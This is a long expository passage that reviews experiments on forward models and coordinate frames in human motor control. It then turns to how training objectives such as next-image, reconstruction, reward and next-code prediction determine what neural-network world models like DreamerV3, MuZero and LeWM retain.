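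The brain's prediction of self-produced touch must include the timing and direction of the stroke. In a 1999 follow-up, Blakemore and colleagues had participants move one robot with the left hand while another robot reproduced the movement on the right palm. The touch felt more ticklish as the experimenters increased the delay between the two movements from 0 to 300 milliseconds, or rotated the direction of the stroke by up to 90 degrees. A general drop in sensitivity to touch during movement, which would need no prediction, can't explain the difference because the hand was moving in every condition.

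More recent work disputes how much prediction, rather than movement, weakens a touch. In 2022, Emily Thomas and colleagues reported that people felt a predicted touch as stronger, not weaker, when it fell on a hand that wasn't moving. Even if Blakemore's interpretation is right, these experiments don't show which variables the brain's model uses, because they concern only the final sensory prediction. The brain could produce that prediction from a model of the arm in joint angles followed by a measurement step, or from a direct association between commands and touches.

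### How a transfer test works

To find out which variables the brain uses, experimenters separate quantities that normally change together. In a common method, people reach with a hidden hand while a cursor shows its position. The computer rotates the cursor's path by, say, 30 degrees, and over many trials people learn to reach 30 degrees the other way. This correction is strongest near the direction they practised and weakens further away.

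*Generalization via superposition* (Poh and Taylor, 2019) describes a typical test of whether the brain stores a learned correction by direction in space (an extrinsic reference frame) or by joint movement (an intrinsic one). A participant learns the correction while reaching straight ahead with the elbow bent at 90 degrees. The two descriptions always agree in this posture, so the experimenters then turn the arm 45 degrees clockwise at the shoulder and leave the elbow as it was. The joint movements that used to carry the hand straight ahead now carry it 45 degrees to the right. The correction should still be strongest for targets straight ahead if the brain stored it by direction in space, but for targets 45 degrees to the right if the brain stored it by joint movement.

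### Force fields and rotated vision

Reza Shadmehr and Ferdinando Mussa-Ivaldi ran the classic test with forces in 1994. People held the handle of a robot arm and reached for targets 10 centimetres away while the robot pushed on the hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. The force bent their paths at first, but the paths straightened with practice. When the experimenters then removed the force without warning, the paths bent the other way. This after-effect shows that people had learned to produce a particular counterforce, since stiffening the arm would have left no after-effect.

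Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi tested whether people's memory of a force field is tied to space or to the joints. The field assisted movement along one line and resisted it along the perpendicular line. If someone learns this field and then turns the whole arm 90 degrees at the shoulder, the joint movements that used to meet resistance now carry the hand along the line where the field gave assistance. A memory tied to the joints would therefore produce the opposite after-effects to a memory tied to space. A field that always pushes to the left of the direction of movement could not distinguish the two, because it stays the same however far the shoulder turns. When people were tested in a different part of the workspace, the after-effects matched a memory tied to the joints.

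When a field is fixed in space, practice at one place may therefore not help at another. Malfait, Gribble and Ostry (2005), in *Generalization of Motor Learning Based on Multiple Field Exposures and Local Adaptation*, found no benefit from training at a single location, but people who trained on both sides of the centre of the workspace performed very well at the centre. This suggests people can combine what they learned in nearby postures, even if no single memory is tied to space.

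Experiments with rotated vision had a different result. In 2000, John Krakauer and colleagues trained people in one arm posture to reach with a cursor whose movement was rotated relative to the hand's, then tested them in another posture. People still corrected accurately when reaching in the practised direction in space, although this now required different joint rotations.

One explanation is that the brain learns two separate mappings, one for how the cursor follows the hand and another for how the arm responds to forces. Krakauer, Ghilardi and Ghez tested this idea in 1999 by having people adapt to both a rotated cursor and a weight on the forearm, which changed the forces needed to move it. Learning one did not disturb memory of the other. They concluded that people use errors in different coordinates to build a kinematic model, which concerns the path of the hand, and a dynamic model,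 which concerns forces.

Tong, Wolpert and Flanagan challenged this conclusion in 2002. The rotation depended on the hand's position, whereas the forces from the weight depended on the hand's acceleration. When they replaced the weight with a force that depended on position, learning it did interfere with learning the rotation. Krakauer's experiment may therefore have shown no interference because the two disturbances depended on different variables, not because the brain learns kinematics and dynamics separately.

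### Mixed coordinates

Studies of rotated vision have also produced conflicting results. Poh and Taylor list several that found joint-based learning, including one by Rotella and colleagues (2015) in which people pushed on a fixed handle. Their learning transferred better to a target that needed similar joint torques than to one in the same direction in space.

Brayanov, Press and Smith (2012), in *Motor Memory Is Encoded as a Gain-Field Combination of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Action Representations*, offered an explanation after testing many directions in the new posture instead of only the two that the rival hypotheses favoured. The correction was strongest between those two directions, so a test with only two targets could favour either hypothesis, depending on small differences in procedure.

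An intermediate peak could arise in two ways. The brain might keep separate extrinsic and intrinsic memories and add their corrections, or it might keep one memory that multiplies the two frames, so that a movement counts as similar to the practised one only if it is similar in both. For example, suppose each frame gives a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. If the posture change separates the curves by 45 degrees, adding and multiplying both give a single peak halfway between them. At 90 degrees, adding gives two peaks, whereas multiplying gives one low peak in the middle. A second experiment by Brayanov and colleagues ruled out separate memories and favoured multiplication. Neuroscientists call this combination a gain field, because one variable scales the response to another.

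Recordings from monkeys make it plausible that forward models use a mixture of variables. *The Frames of Reference of the Motor-Visual Aftereffect* distinguishes cells that fire for a particular turn of the wrist, wherever it takes the hand, from cells that fire for a particular destination, whichever movement leads there. In 1999, Kakei, Hoffman and Strick recorded from the motor cortex with the wrist in three postures. About half of the direction-sensitive cells followed the direction of movement in space, and about a third had activity like that of muscles.

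Poh and Taylor suspected that the mixture came from people using two kinds of learning at once. People often notice the rotation and deliberately aim to one side, while an implicit process changes their reaches without their knowledge. To isolate deliberate aiming, the researchers waited until 1.5 seconds after each reach to show the cursor to one group of 16 people, a delay that largely prevents implicit learning. They told another 16 to ignore the cursor, which always moved 30 degrees to one side of the target wherever the hand went. A third group of 16 did the ordinary task.

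In the new posture, deliberate aiming became weaker but its peak hardly moved, so it mostly followed directions in space. The implicit correction kept its strength, but its peak shifted part of the way towards the joint-based prediction. A weighted sum of the two patterns explained almost 85% of the variance in the third group's pattern. But the implicit correction also mixed spatial and joint-based coordinates, so the mixture doesn't arise only from deliberate aiming.

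Shadmehr (2005) inferred from patterns of transfer that people learn force fields with elements tuned to movement of the joints and muscles, and that the arm's position scales the elements' response. However, *Force field generalization and the internal representation of motor learning* (2019) trained eight groups, each in a different direction, and tested each group in the other seven. Learning spread unequally to the left and right of the practised direction, and the imbalance varied between groups with no consistent pattern. Correcting for how strongly the arm resists being pushed in each direction didn't remove the inconsistency. A standard model for inferring variables from transfer therefore produced inconsistent results for the same task.

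It is also hard to infer a memory's frame from how well it transfers to the other arm. In the horizontal plane, an intrinsic (joint-based) memory of a push to the right becomes a push to the left when the other arm uses it, while an extrinsic memory remains a push to the right. *Enhanced crosslimb transfer of force-field learning for dynamics that are identical* reports better transfer in a vertical plane, where the two frames agree, but notes that when they disagree, many combinations of weights give the same result. For example, if the other arm shows 40% of the original correction, the memory could be 70% extrinsic and 30% intrinsic and fully available to that arm (70 − 30 = 40), or 90% extrinsic and 10% intrinsic but only half available ((90 − 10) / 2 = 40).

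The relevant variables may also include more than the present state of the arm. *Motor Planning, Not Execution, Separates Motor Memories* reports that people can learn opposite force fields for the same reach if they plan a different follow-through for each, even if they don't carry it out. A model of the arm's physics wouldn't need to include the planned follow-through, because the arm responds to a given push in the same way whatever the person plans to do next. People in these tasks therefore learn more than a model of the arm's physics.

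Training also affects which variables people use. *Learning context shapes bimanual control strategy and generalization of novel dynamics* found that people in a two-handed task could associate a force with the movement of either hand, depending on the combinations of movements they trained on. This resembles the braked cart, where a narrow range of inputs left several laws equally consistent with the data.

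### Predicting the next image on the retina

Evidence for prediction in sensory coordinates comes from eye movements. Each cell in a monkey's parietal cortex responds to light in one region of the retina, its receptive field. In 1992, Jean-René Duhamel, Carol Colby and Michael Goldberg found that, just before the eye jumps, some of these cells start to respond to a light outside their current receptive field if the movement will bring the light into that field. The signal can't come from the retina alone, because the eye hasn't moved yet.

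In Grush's terms, this looks like a modal emulator. It is also one of the two easy cases Wexler accepted in his commentary, so a brain could do this without a model of objects in space.

Marc Sommer and Robert Wurtz traced part of the command's route through a relay in the thalamus, which carries eye-movement signals from the brainstem to the frontal cortex. In 2006 they reported that blocking this relay weakened the shift of receptive fields in the frontal cells. But in 2014 Marc Zirnsak and colleagues found that receptive fields in the same frontal area moved towards the target of the eye movement rather than to where they would be afterwards. Such shifts would not be predictions of the next image, but might reflect greater attention to the target, so the interpretation of the frontal cells remains in dispute.

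### The cerebellum

Researchers have long suspected that the cerebellum contains the forward model of the arm. In 2007, Chris Miall and colleagues briefly disrupted the cerebellum with magnetic pulses while people moved an arm and prepared to reach for a target. The reaches missed as if people had planned them from where the hand had been 138 milliseconds earlier. This would fit the loss of a forward model, which makes up for this kind of delay. But the result doesn't show which variables the model uses, because disrupting any system that keeps the estimate of the hand up to date would cause the same error.

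In 2006, Siavash Pasalar and colleagues recorded from Purkinje cells, which carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, while monkeys followed a circling target with one hand and a robot applied various forces. The cells' activity varied with the position, direction and speed of the hand but hardly changed with the forces. An inverse model, which calculates muscle commands, should have responded to the forces, so the result favours a forward model of the hand's path. However, Munetaka Shidara and colleagues had found in 1993 that Purkinje cells involved in eye movements fired as expected of an inverse model, so the cerebellum may contain both kinds.

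Other cells carry the difference between prediction and sensation. In 2015, Jessica Brooks, Jerome Carriot and Kathleen Cullen described cells deep in the cerebellum that respond when an experimenter turns a monkey's head but hardly at all when the monkey turns its own head. When a motor began to resist the monkey's own head movements, the cells responded strongly. Over many movements the response faded, as it would if a forward model were learning to predict the new sensations. The predicted quantity is close to the signal from the balance organs in the inner ear.

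Tanaka and colleagues examined the whole cerebellar circuit, using recordings from monkeys making wrist movements. They could reconstruct the cerebellum's input a short time in the future from its current output. This fits a forward model but doesn't determine which coordinates the model uses, since a weighted sum of cells could reconstruct the future input equally well in many coordinate systems.

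The cerebral cortex is involved too. Mathis and colleagues used light to silence the touch area of the cortex in mice while a force field disturbed their forelimbs. The mice stopped adapting but kept the adaptation they already had. Updating the memory and using it therefore depend on at least partly different circuits. Mathis and Schneider (2021) describe a similar approach in which Takei and colleagues inactivated either a parietal or a premotor area in monkeys resisting pushes on the arm. Takei's team then changed one part of a control model at a time, such as the forward model or the Kalman gain, and compared the model's errors with the monkeys' errors. This comparison can link a brain area to a function only if the control model divides the functions as the brain does.

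### Imagery

If people run a forward model off-line when they imagine things, as Grush holds, moving the hand should affect what they imagine. Wexler, Kosslyn and Berthoz tested this in 1998. Participants mentally rotated a shape to compare it with another while turning a handle they couldn't see. They were faster and made fewer errors when the handle and the imagined shape turned in the same direction.

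Grush's opponents, often called simulation theorists, think that imagery needs only the motor areas. A command to turn a handle contains no information about how a shape looks, so Wexler's result is harder to explain on their view than if something converts commands into changes in an image. But the shapes turned in the plane of the picture, so a rule for rotating pictures would be enough to explain the result. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people emulate the object.

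Imagined movement also affects learning. In 2018, Hannah Sheahan and colleagues found that people could learn opposite force fields even when they only imagined the different follow-throughs. This supports the claim, accepted by both sides, that imagery and planning share a motor process, but it doesn't show whether an emulator also produces the feeling of the imagined movement.

### Adaptation without a forward model

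The transfer tests depend on the assumption, which may be wrong, that people adapt by changing a forward model. On this view, the brain learns to predict where the cursor will go and then uses the new prediction to choose a better command. Haith and Krakauer, now two of the main critics of this view, argued in an earlier chapter that learning in adaptation tasks probably depends mostly on changes to a forward model.

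The alternative is that an error changes the control policy, the mapping from goals to commands, without passing through a prediction. If the cursor lands left of the target, the brain aims further right next time. Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2020), in *Implicit adaptation is driven by direct policy updates rather than forward-model-based learning*, note that the policy is often called an inverse model. Direct learning still needs some knowledge of the body. Wolpert and his co-authors (1998) point out that errors reach the brain in sensory coordinates, and the brain must convert them into motor errors. But this conversion may be as crude as a rule to push further right when the cursor lands left of the target.

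In ordinary tasks the two theories predict almost the same behaviour. *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?* (Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith, 2021) therefore used a mirror-reversed cursor, which goes left when the hand goes right. Suppose the target is 2 degrees to the right and the learner corrects half of each error. The hand goes 2 degrees right, the cursor appears 2 degrees left, and the error is 4 degrees. Direct learning moves the hand another 2 degrees right, which makes the error larger. Over the first three trials, the hand goes 2, 4 and 7 degrees right.

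A forward model could make the same mistake at first. If it can learn only a fixed offset, it leads to the same commands of 2, 4 and 7 degrees. But a forward model that can also learn how the outcome changes with the command could represent the reversal after two trials. The controller could then choose 2 degrees left and hit the target.

In three experiments with 47 participants, Hadjiosif and colleagues found that implicit adaptation made the errors larger. Its time course and its pattern across targets fitted direct policy learning, not learning through a forward model. However, the fixed-offset calculation suggests that behaviour can rule out a forward model only if we assume something about which mappings the model can learn, since a very rigid forward model may be hard to distinguish from no forward model.

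If Hadjiosif and colleagues are right, most transfer tests have measured the controller's variables. Shadmehr's analysis of force fields describes what people learn as a model of inverse dynamics, so the joint coordinates he found would belong to the controller, which produces commands, and not to a forward model, which predicts their results. The two could use different variables. Hadjiosif and colleagues accept clear evidence that the brain has forward models that adapt and help to track the state of the body. They question only whether people use these models to plan movements.

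Mirror reversal may also be a special case. Telgen, Parvin and Diedrichsen, in *Mirror Reversal and Visual Rotation Are Learned and Consolidated via Separate Mechanisms*, argue that people learn mirror reversals and rotations by different processes. That limits what mirror experiments can show about ordinary adaptation, although Hadjiosif and colleagues studied implicit adaptation, which continues under the mirror even though it makes performance worse. Wang and Taylor, in *Implicit adaptation to mirror reversal is in the correct coordinate system*, agree that implicit adaptation goes in the wrong direction but argue that it uses the right coordinates for the task.

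Some newer results favour a role for prediction. In *Evidence for an efferent-based prediction contributing to implicit motor adaptation*, Szarka, Kim and colleagues (2025) had people "reach" by pushing on a handle that couldn't move. The cursor always went to one side of the target, and people adapted. Because the felt position of the hand never changed, the researchers suggest that the error came from comparing the cursor with a prediction based on the motor command. This weakens theories that rely only on felt position, but people could still feel the force they were producing. The experiment also concerns the source of the error signal, so it leaves open whether the brain uses an error calculated from a predicted outcome to change the policy directly.

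A rival theory relies on the felt position of the hand. According to *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment*, the sight of the cursor changes where people feel their hand to be, and they adapt until the felt position is back on the target. The paper acknowledges that the evidence for this is correlational.

Implicit adaptation may not be a single process either. In *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) delayed the cursor by 1.5 seconds to prevent the automatic recalibration that sensory prediction errors drive. They increased the rotation by half a degree per trial, up to 70 degrees, so that people couldn't easily settle on a strategy. When people were then told to reach straight for the target, they still missed by 10 to 14 degrees. This error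 was larger in people who expected their own movements to drift and smaller in people who knew about the rotation in advance. The researchers attribute it to a process they call implicit aiming, which affects how actions are selected, whereas recalibration affects how they are executed. A forward model might therefore be involved in only one of these processes.

People may adapt to force fields by aiming at a shifted target rather than by changing their policy, the mapping from goals to actions. Models in which the policy changes predict that the after-effect will be a mirror image of the first disturbed path. Moullet, Roby-Brami and Guigon (2022), in *What is the nature of motor adaptation to dynamic perturbations?*, found that the mirror image was missing or much weaker than predicted. Their results fit the shifted-target explanation.

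The clearest separation of prediction from control comes from patients with cerebellar damage. In 2012, Jun Izawa, Sarah Criscimagna-Hemminger and Reza Shadmehr gradually rotated the cursor for these patients and for healthy people. Both groups changed their reaches, and the changes spread to nearby targets in similar ways. When they reached without a target and reported where their hand had gone, the healthy people's reports had shifted as expected if a forward model had learned the rotation, but the patients' reports had shifted much less. People can therefore learn new commands without learning equally well to predict the results of those commands. To find which variables the forward model uses, experimenters would have to change the arm's posture and test how the reports transfer, as well as the reaches. They would also have to distinguish a change in the prediction from a change in where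 people feel their hand is.

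## How the training target shapes a learned world model

Anyone who builds an emulator from a neural network has to choose a training target, which is what the network learns to predict. This choice affects which facts about the world the network keeps. The four common kinds of target are the next image, the current image rebuilt from a small internal code, future rewards, and the next internal code.

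The differences are easiest to see in a scene that contains something irrelevant. A cart on a track carries a hinged pole, and a controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The wall behind has 100 lamps, each randomly on or off at every step. Four numbers are enough to predict the cart and the pole: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller receives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, and the lamps do not affect the reward.

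In the formulas below, o is the current camera image, a is the push and r is the reward. A prime marks the value at the next step and a hat marks a prediction. Training adjusts the network to reduce a number called the loss, L.

### Predicting the next image

An interactive video generator predicts the next image from the images so far and the latest action. One way to write its loss is

L = −ln p(o′ | images so far, a),

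where p is the probability that the model gave to the image that came next. A certain and correct prediction costs nothing. A random lamp costs at least ln 2 = 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), because no model can do better than even odds. The 100 lamps therefore cost 69 nats per step, however long training lasts. Now suppose a model can't tell which way the pole is swinging, and gives even odds to two possible next positions. That adds another 0.69 nats, or about 1% of the total.

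The model has to learn what the lamps look like and how often they are lit, but it doesn't have to predict which ones will come on. If the lamps followed a repeating programme, the model would have to learn that too. This target lets a model ignore only what never affects an image, such as the colour of the motor inside the cart.

Many current generators are diffusion models. During training, a computer adds random noise ε to the real next image, and the network learns to estimate that noise:

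L = ‖ε − ε̂(o′ + ε, images so far, a)‖².

The network generates an image by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time. The final image shows a definite pattern of lit lamps. A network trained to minimise the squared error of the image itself would instead produce an image with every lamp half lit.

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that models of this kind usually have no separate state and use the record of past images instead. They can get the pole's angular velocity from the change in angle between the last two images. In the terms used for the ring of eight cells, such a model is a pixel emulator with a long memory.

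Google DeepMind's Genie series is the best-known example. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024), Genie 2 was a diffusion model, and DeepMind said little about its training except that it used a large set of videos. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced a successor that turns a text prompt into a scene people can explore at 24 images per second. Google, quoted in PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025), explained that if a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to refer back to what it showed then. A minute is 1,440 images, and the model has to refer back several times a second.

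Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026 as a research preview. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had already claimed "a few minutes" for Genie 3, but *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, explains that the doubling is relative to the trial version of Genie 3. According to SMARTmania's *Genie 4*, DeepMind concedes that details and object permanence can still drift.

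With Genie 4, some of the dynamics can also come from a language model. SMARTmania describes how a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, breaks a goal into steps and checks the generated images to see whether each step has happened. In a robotics demonstration, another Gemini model passes its steps to Genie 4 as text captions. If the pole falls over in such a system, the video model may have predicted the fall from the pole's earlier motion, or a caption may have specified it. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem about a falling apple in a video made from a text prompt. A realistic fall is therefore weak evidence that the video model itself emulates a pole.

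It is difficult to say which world model leads at the end of 2026. Google calls Genie 4 its most realistic and interactive one, and the Indian Express names Runway's GWM Worlds 2 as a recent rival. Both generate video, while the systems described below mostly control robots or play games, so a ranking by picture quality would not apply to those systems. Before Genie 4 appeared, Google's researchers told heise online, in *Like 2021 with LLMs*, that companies were building very different things under the name "world model" and that direct comparison was hardly possible.

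### Rebuilding the image from a code

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a model that it could run without images. The survey *World Models* credits them with reviving the idea for modern neural networks. Their model has two parts. An autoencoder learns to squeeze each image into a short code z and to rebuild the image from it. A recurrent network, which carries a memory h from step to step, then learns to predict the next code. The two losses are

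L₁ = ‖o − ô(z)‖² + a penalty on the information in z,

L₂ = −ln p(z′ | z, h, a).

The autoencoder finishes training before the recurrent network starts, so its code contains whatever helps to redraw a single image. Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that, as a result, the code preserved irrelevant brick patterns on the walls in a shooting game but lost the road tiles that the driver needed in a driving game.

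DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2023, trains all its parts together. At each step, the memory h takes in the previous code and action. One network, q, produces the code z from h and the new image. Another, p, guesses the code from h alone. A decoder then rebuilds the image and the reward from h and z. Without its weights and some minor terms, the loss is

L = −ln p(o | h, z) − ln p(r | h, z) + KL(q(z | h, o) ‖ p(z | h)).

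The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the code made with the image differs from the guess made without it. Information predictable from the memory adds almost nothing to this term, and surprising information adds more.

Storing a lamp in the code lowers this loss only if the lamp covers enough pixels. Suppose that lit pixels count as 1 and dark ones as 0, and that the image term is half the squared error, summed over pixels. If the code omits a lamp, the decoder's best prediction for each of its pixels is 0.5, which adds ½ × 0.25 = 0.125 nats per pixel to the loss. Storing the lamp adds 0.69 nats through the last term. Omitting the lamp therefore gives the lower loss if it covers 5 pixels (0.625 nats) but not if it covers 6 (0.75 nats). So a model trained on this target can leave out unpredictable things that are small in the picture, whether or not they matter to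 the controller.

The model is less likely to leave the pole out of its memory than a lamp of the same size, because the pole's next angle is mostly predictable and so takes little information to store. The memory also has to include the pole's angular velocity, which isn't visible in a single image, because the model couldn't predict each new angle without it.

Hafner and two co-authors published a successor, Dreamer 4, in 2025. It is closer to a video generator because it first trains an autoencoder and then uses a method related to diffusion to predict the autoencoder's codes.

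### Predicting rewards and values

MuZero, the game-playing program, never rebuilds the image. One network turns recent images into a code. A second takes a code and an action to the next code and a reward. A third reads two things from each code: the value v, which is the total reward still to come, and a policy p, which gives the probability of choosing each action. In training, the model runs five steps ahead using the actions that the program really took, and the loss adds up its errors:

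L = Σₖ [ℓ(r̂ₖ, rₖ) + ℓ(v̂ₖ, vₖ) + ℓ(p̂ₖ, πₖ)].

Here ℓ measures the error in a prediction, k counts the steps, rₖ is the reward received, vₖ is an estimate of value from later play, and πₖ is the policy that MuZero's search recommended. No term compares the code predicted for step k with the image at step k.

A model with this target can ignore the lamps completely, even if they fill most of the picture. Depending on the data, it may also ignore things that a controller needs. If the training data come from a controller that never lets the pole fall, the reward is always 1 and, with a discount factor of 0.99, the value is always 100. The model can predict both without keeping track of the pole's angle. It still needs the angle to predict the policy, because the recommended push depends on which way the pole is leaning.

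TD-MPC2, a 2024 system for controlling simulated robots, adds a further target. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents a platform for comparing world models, classes it as reward-driven but notes that its training also matches each predicted code to the code of the image that follows. At each step, and again without the weights, the loss is

L = ‖ẑ′ − sg(z′)‖² + ℓ(r̂, r) + ℓ(q̂, q),

where q is the value of taking an action in the current state. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training moves the prediction towards z′ but doesn't move z′ towards the prediction.

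The new term favours codes that leave out the lamps, because nothing can predict a random lamp. But it doesn't guarantee that the code contains the pole, because with data from the perfect controller, a code that never changed would make all three terms zero.

### Predicting the next code

The main danger for JEPAs is collapse, where the encoder gives every image the same code. JEPAs use only the first term of TD-MPC2's loss, and they differ from one another mainly in how they prevent collapse.

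Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learns its code from more than a million hours of internet video. Training hides part of each clip, and the network predicts the codes of the hidden patches:

L = ‖ẑ − sg(z̄)‖₁.

The target code z̄ comes from a second encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's, which in practice prevents collapse. For robots, Meta's researchers froze the encoder and used about 62 hours of recordings to train a new predictor that also receives the robot's action. Freezing the encoder prevents the code from collapsing, but also from acquiring anything the robot needs that the video training left out.

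LeWM, introduced in *LeWorldModel* (2026), trains its encoder and predictor together from recordings of the task. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, write its loss as

L = ‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + λ SIGReg(Z),

where Z is a batch of codes and λ sets the weight of the second term. SIGReg penalises the batch if its distribution differs from a standard Gaussian, which is the constraint that LeJEPA also uses. A constant code would violate it badly. Chen and colleagues report that LeWM plans more than 50 times faster than DINO-WM, a model with a large frozen encoder, and gets comparable results.

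Which features LeWM can ignore depends on how predictable they are. Suppose the code is a single number with the variance of 1 that SIGReg requires. If it records the state of the lamps, the prediction error is 1, because the best available guess is the average. If it records the pole's angle, and 90% of the angle's variance is predictable from one step to the next, the error is 0.1, so encoding the pole gives a lower loss. But if the lamps are replaced with a poster that stays the same throughout each recording and differs between recordings, a code that identifies the poster has an error of 0, which is lower than the pole's. A longer code has room for both, but a detailed photograph can supply many equally predictable features.

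Chen and colleagues found this effect in a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube. For each recording, they replaced the distant background with a newly chosen photograph that stayed fixed throughout, and left the arm, the cube and the dynamics unchanged. The success rate of LeWM's plans fell from 74% to 52%. In a two-dimensional plot of the codes, images from the same recording clustered tightly even when the arm and cube were in very different positions. Chen and colleagues call this "static collapse". They used the same training settings with both backgrounds, so retuning LeWM might restore some of the lost performance.

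Their remedy is to add a training target that the background doesn't help predict. The network has to pick out the true next image from other images in the same recording, which all share the same background. Some of those images may show nearly the same movement, so the method gives partial credit based on how similar their motion is. With this addition, the success rate rose to 78% with the photographs as the background, and from 14% to 54% on tasks with more cluttered scenes.

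Other researchers require that the action can be recovered from two successive codes. In the scene with the cart, this favours information about the cart and pole over information about the lamps and posters, because the push changes only the cart and pole. But an action target doesn't train the codes to retain information about things the controller can't influence, such as a ball about to roll onto the track.

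### Known coordinates beside a distractor

A loss determines which codes are good enough, but training might produce any of them. Vakalis built artificial scenes whose true state is known to find out what networks keep in practice. The work is a single-author preprint that uses small networks and no natural images.

In the main experiments, a fixed formula turns a few slowly changing numbers into part of a 64 by 64 image. A distractor that varies much more is mixed into the same image. Vakalis trained a network modelled on DreamerV3, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to read those numbers from its latent code.

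The score is R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction accounts for. If an angle has a variance of 4 and the probe's mean squared error is 1, R² is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0. A linear probe could predict the hidden numbers from the images themselves with an R² of about 0.85, so a low score for the code means the network discarded information it had received.

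In a task with four hidden numbers, Vakalis first trained the network to predict a reward equal to a fixed weighted sum of them. R² for the whole four-dimensional state was 0.10. When the network instead had to predict all four numbers, R² rose to 0.765. The network still learned from the single reward, since a probe could read the weighted sum with an R² of 0.487. If the four numbers vary equally and independently, reading one direction out of four at 0.487 and the rest at zero gives an overall R² of about 0.12, close to the measured 0.10. When the reward was tied to the distractor, the probe could read the distractor with an R² of 0.874.

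The two conditions also differed in how the network received and predicted its target, so Vakalis ran another test that changed only the number of independent targets. The pole's angle and twice that angle count as one independent target, while angle plus position and angle minus position count as two. The probe found as many of the hidden numbers as there were independent targets, from one through four. Increasing the weight of a single target didn't lead the probe to find a second number, and shuffling the targets between images removed the effect.

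When the targets were values, the count was the same on average over three training runs, and the average R² for the whole state rose from 0.11 to 0.27, 0.47 and 0.55 as targets were added. Here the total weight of the value targets also increased with their number, so the R² figures are less reliable than the count. The result fits Grimm and colleagues' proof that a larger family of value functions constrains a value-equivalent model more tightly.

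A single reward can teach a network more than one thing. Vakalis used linear targets, for which the count is exact, and notes that a nonlinear reward can depend on several directions at once. For example, if the cart's reward falls with the sum of the squared angle and the squared position, a network needs information about both to predict that one number.

The targets also matter only for what the network hasn't already learned another way. In a second environment, each image showed all four numbers clearly, so rebuilding the image was enough for the network to keep them all, and a single reward gave at least 90% of the performance achieved with the full set of values. For the cart, this suggests that a reward target makes little difference when the model already has to redraw a large, clearly visible pole, and more difference when the pole is faint and the lamps are bright.

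Where the network stores what it learns also depends on which part of its state is used for the prediction. DreamerV3's state consists of the memory h and the code z. When the prediction could use both, the network met its target through h, and z still mostly encoded the distractor. The hidden numbers appeared in z only after Vakalis restricted the prediction to z. A researcher who examined only z in an unrestricted network might wrongly conclude that the network had not learned the task.

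None of these counts shows which variables the network uses, because a linear probe can recover variables from a mixture like the one in the sum-and-difference emulator.

### A variable that hardly affects the loss

In another environment, Vakalis studied a quantity that no single image reveals. In each episode, an observed value x changes according to x′ = θx + noise, where θ is fixed within an episode but differs between episodes. One can estimate θ by multiplying each value by the next and averaging the products. If x has a variance of 1, the average equals θ. The friction in the cart's wheels would be a similar quantity if it varied between recordings.

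A simple regression on these products recovered θ from the input with an R² of 0.81. Vakalis then trained five networks to predict the next token, meaning the next item in the sequence of observations, and found no readable θ in any of them. Every score was within about 0.02 of zero.

This is probably because θ hardly improves the predictions. A perfect forecaster that also uses the history to estimate θ has a loss on x that is 0.041 to 0.045 nats lower than that of the best forecast from the current value of x alone. Since x is one of seven parts of the observation, the average reduction is about 0.006 nats, or 0.3% of the total loss of roughly 1.8.

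Vakalis then added an output that had to predict θ, keeping the network design, data and number of training steps the same. In one training run, θ became readable with an R² of 0.78. In a second run, the network memorised the training episodes instead, and R² reached 0.73 only after Vakalis weighted the new target ten times as heavily. The analysis is exploratory because Vakalis did it after a planned test had failed to find θ.

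The prediction loss was 1.81 to 1.84 without the extra output and 1.80 to 1.87 with it, so networks that contained θ predicted about as well as networks that apparently didn't. As with the lookup table for the elbow, low prediction error in these trained networks doesn't reveal which variables they contain. The result is also a reason to doubt that a model must learn a physical constant because the constant would help it predict, since the help may be too small to affect training.

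### When two sources carry the same variable

In the experiment described earlier, calculating how much each source of information lowers the loss did not reliably predict which source the network would use. The network relied on single images both when the calculation favoured them and when it favoured changes over time. Measurement error can't explain this, because the calculated difference in the second case was about 51 standard errors.

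The same network design could learn the variable from changes over time alone. When Vakalis removed the information in single images during training, a probe read the variable with an R² of 0.90. When single images do contain the information, a network may learn from them first because they are easier to use, which would leave little error to drive learning from the changes. Vakalis mentions this explanation but didn't test it.

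Even the full training recipe may not determine the outcome. Vakalis ran one experiment 20 times with the same design, data and schedule, in a setting where the network could only just learn the variable from changes over time. The variable became readable above the chosen threshold in nine of the 20 runs. With a quarter of the training, it did not pass the threshold in any run.

Information may be present even when a probe scores below such a threshold. In one series of tests, the probe failed to read the variable from changes over time, but those changes improved the network's predictions by about 0.015 nats per token, so the network must have been using the information in a form the linear probe missed.

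### Which codes help a robot?

*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared training targets on Bridge V2, a set of about 60,000 recordings of a real robot arm handling household objects. Every model used the same kind of diffusion network to predict the next code from earlier codes and actions, and only the frozen encoder that produced the codes differed. Three encoders came from autoencoders trained to rebuild images. The other three, which the paper calls semantic, came from networks trained on other tasks, including V-JEPA 2.1, which learned to predict codes, and SigLIP 2, which learned to match images with text.

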